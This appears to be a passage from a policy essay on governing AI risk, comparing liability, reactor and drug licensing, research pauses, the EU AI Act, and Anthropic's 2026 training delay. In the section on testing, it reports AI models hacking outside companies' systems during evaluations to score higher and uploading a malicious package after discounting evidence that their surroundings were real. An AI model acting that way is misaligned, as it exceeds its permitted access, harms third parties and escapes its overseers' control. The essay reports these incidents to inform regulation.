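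AI companies are richer than most utilities, but they could also do more harm. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). At $5 million per death, that would cover damages for about 16,000 deaths, and nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. Companies would then pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe happened, but only if a small accident came first. Amodei also thinks liability is not enough and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because liability alone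 does not give companies the right incentives.

### Permission beforehand

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and the Commission must find that the public has "adequate protection". A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the Commission may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, but may consider it when requiring protection beyond that level. British regulators similarly combine a fixed minimum with cost-benefit analysis.

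Since 1986, the Commission has also had a published goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. It took that risk to be about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million a year. A reactor can get a licence without meeting the goal, but it is an example of a threshold that regulators derived from the background risk of everyday life.

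Medicines regulators weigh a drug's risks against its benefits for the patients who will take it, instead of applying such a number. The US Food and Drug Administration has required evidence of safety before sale since 1938, and of effectiveness since 1962. It may approve a cancer drug that kills some patients but would reject a headache pill that did the same. This approach is reasonable when the person who runs the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse. A reactor's neighbours cannot refuse, so reactor licensing is the better model for technologies that endanger third parties.

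Prior approval carries out the duty better than liability does, because it applies before anyone is exposed to the risk and requires the applicant to show that the technology is safe. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith argues that a company whose product might kill everyone should have to produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also argues that it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that the product meets clear safety standards.

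The usual worry about licensing is that regulators will refuse too much, because the public blames officials for accidents they permitted but seldom for cures they delayed. That is a reason to make regulators publish their reasons and meet deadlines, but it is a weaker objection to requiring a license for a product that could kill people other than its buyers.

### Pausing and banning research

A conditional pause restricts less than a licence, because work continues until a test finds something dangerous. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, an AI developer would stop certain work whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then stop related work too, and all of them would resume only when they had adequate safeguards. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently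 dangerous capabilities. But such a pause depends on the quality of the tests, and it begins only after the dangerous model exists.

In 2014 the American government paused some virus research without waiting for a test result. It withheld money from new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals, and asked privately funded laboratories to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects at first, though officials exempted ten of them over the next three years. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A panel could recommend funding only if the likely benefits justified the risks and researchers had no safer way to answer the same question, a condition close to Steigleder's test of normative inevitability.

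The panel worked in private, however. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the panel had approved new work by Fouchier and by a laboratory in Wisconsin, and other scientists complained that they could not see its reasoning. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written another policy. All these measures worked through federal grants, so none of them directly bound a laboratory that took no federal money, even though the people who might catch an escaped virus have the same objection whoever pays for the experiment.

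A ban is easiest to justify before anyone depends on the technology. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would build them from the mirror images. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had once hoped to make mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might not control them. The bacteria could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world.

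"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in Science in 2024, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that this would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It estimated that the technology was at least a decade away, so a ban now would sacrifice little, and chemists could still make mirror-image molecules for medicines. This is a good example of a proportionate ban. But the recommendation has no legal force and will be harder to uphold as the techniques become cheaper.

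### When the test is the danger

Many rules take effect only when a company releases its product, but testing can also endanger outsiders. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

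Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to the company's September assessment, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

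Both companies paused some of their training after the July incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks.

Nobody is known to have died, but whether such tests breach the threshold duty depends on the risk beforehand. Suppose a company runs 2,000 tests a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling one of the country's 6,000 hospitals. The chance that at least one test disables a hospital that year is about 2%. Even if every patient in that hospital died, a patient in any particular hospital would face a risk of about 1 in 300,000, well below a limit of 1 in 10,000. The company should still disconnect its test machines from the internet, which is cheap, but no patient could insist that it stop testing altogether.

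But if the model could cause a global catastrophe by escaping, a limit on deployment alone is too narrow, because the model could escape without being deployed. A shared risk budget has to include models the public never sees for the same reason.

Regulators cannot simply ban dangerous tests, because tests supply much of the evidence a licence would depend on. Other licensing systems regulate the tests. The operator of a new American reactor needs permission to load fuel and run the reactor at low power. A drug company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration before the first volunteer takes a dose, and the agency can stop the trial. Regulators could similarly require an AI developer to show that its test machines are isolated, and to let an outsider check them, before it runs a model that might be dangerous.

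### What governments and companies do about AI

Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest obligations cover models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

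These powers partly satisfy the duty, because the Commission can act before anyone is harmed. But providers do not need its approval to release a model, and the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. Companies that follow the accompanying code of practice decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in "real world conditions". It is unclear how this applies to a test that was meant to stay in the laboratory but reached the internet. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The threshold duty favours reading the exemption narrowly, because a company is just as exposed when a model breaks into its systems, whatever the testers intended.

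In the United States, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so people at risk can hardly rely on it, because the companies are free to abandon their promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Earlier that month, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had called the summer's break-ins a "warning shot."

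Many of the industry's employees want governments to be able to do more. In July 2026 they published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped people with different views to sign, and reproduces an early count that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

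Critics attacked the petition from both sides. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists charges of virtue signalling, naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Some critics also asked why the companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, thought the wording too mild. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about it in the same way.

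The critics are right that a company whose system exceeds the limit must withhold it without waiting for the US government to act. But only a law can bind the company's rivals, and if governments develop ways to inspect AI projects now, they will later have less violent options than bombing them.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei may be sincere, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits.

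### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

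Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagreed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result does not independently support Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies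 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

These estimates measure lost time, but the duty concerns the risk that remains when the company goes ahead. Six weeks could be enough to repair one known security flaw but far too little to make a more capable model trustworthy. Anthropic announced a month for restarting, but under the duty it should restart only if the risk is below the limit.

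The law that Amodei (2026) outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would come closer. Governments would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports letting governments block dangerous models, but he would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because he thinks nobody can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid disputed judgements. Computing power is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can check whether a company has stayed under the cap.

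The measures differ in what triggers them and in whether they include a limit on the chance of harm:

| Measure | Trigger | Limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | An accident | None |
| US reactor licensing | Building or running a reactor | "Adequate protection", and a goal of about 1 in 2 million a year |
| Approval of medicines | Human trials and sale | None; officials weigh risks against benefits |
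| 2014 pause on virus research | The virus and the type of experiment | None |
| Proposed ban on mirror bacteria | Any attempt to create them | None, but strong evidence of safety would lift it |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Mainly computing power used in training | Companies set their own |
| Amodei's proposed law | A model's capabilities | None stated |
| Anthropic's delay | The company's own decision | None |

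Only reactor licensing uses anything like the threshold t, but a rule can rest on a threshold without mentioning it. A speed limit, for example, can rest on an estimate of how many pedestrians would die at higher speeds. The duty supports the pause on virus research if the expected deaths were anywhere near Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, and it supports the ban on mirror bacteria until somebody can show that the chance of catastrophe is small. It could support Amodei's law if somebody derived its capability thresholds from a limit on risk. Anthropic's delay may still be a good idea, but nobody has connected its length to any level of risk.

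### What restraint costs

Carlsmith wants governments to prepare the means to slow AI development. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need it to survive. He observes that if it does, their plan amounts to dying. But he also thinks that badly designed restraint could do more harm than good.

He worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can approve a technology without controlling it, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no equally neutral regulator. If the United States asked an international agency to approve its next model, it would have to reveal its methods to inspectors who might pass them to China. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects, or one country might use military dominance to impose the rules on everyone else. Either arrangement would give enormous power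 to whoever controlled the surviving project.

Chips are also easier to police than ideas. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Ho and colleagues later estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would shorten the catch-up time to about 15 months.

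A pause would probably slow these improvements, since researchers need computing power to find them. Governments could be confident of preventing them everywhere only with a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. This is a good argument for limiting chips and large data centres rather than trying to control all AI research, even though such limits may gain only a few years.

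Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states, perhaps permanently. Carlsmith takes this seriously but denies that rivals are bound to race. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing would raise the risk to your country from 10% to 50%, so each side has a selfish reason to keep an agreement if it expects the other to keep it.

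Finally, a longer pause means longer exposure to diseases, wars and engineered pandemics that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith assumes that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year (he thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is too high) and that humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On these figures, even if superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects safety research to keep achieving that yearly reduction for years, though perhaps not for decades.

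He therefore objects to very demanding conditions for ending a pause. A 2025 open letter, reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". If the remaining risk were small and hardly falling, waiting for a consensus could increase the total danger.

The threshold duty faces the same objection, because it also sets a fixed standard. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone, research lowers that chance by only 0.05 percentage points a year, and a successful launch would remove the 0.1% yearly risk from other catastrophes. Waiting another year would raise the total chance of extinction by about 0.05 points, even though 1% is far above the duty's limit. The exception for normative inevitability could apply if independent reviewers agreed that there was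 no safer way to remove the other dangers.
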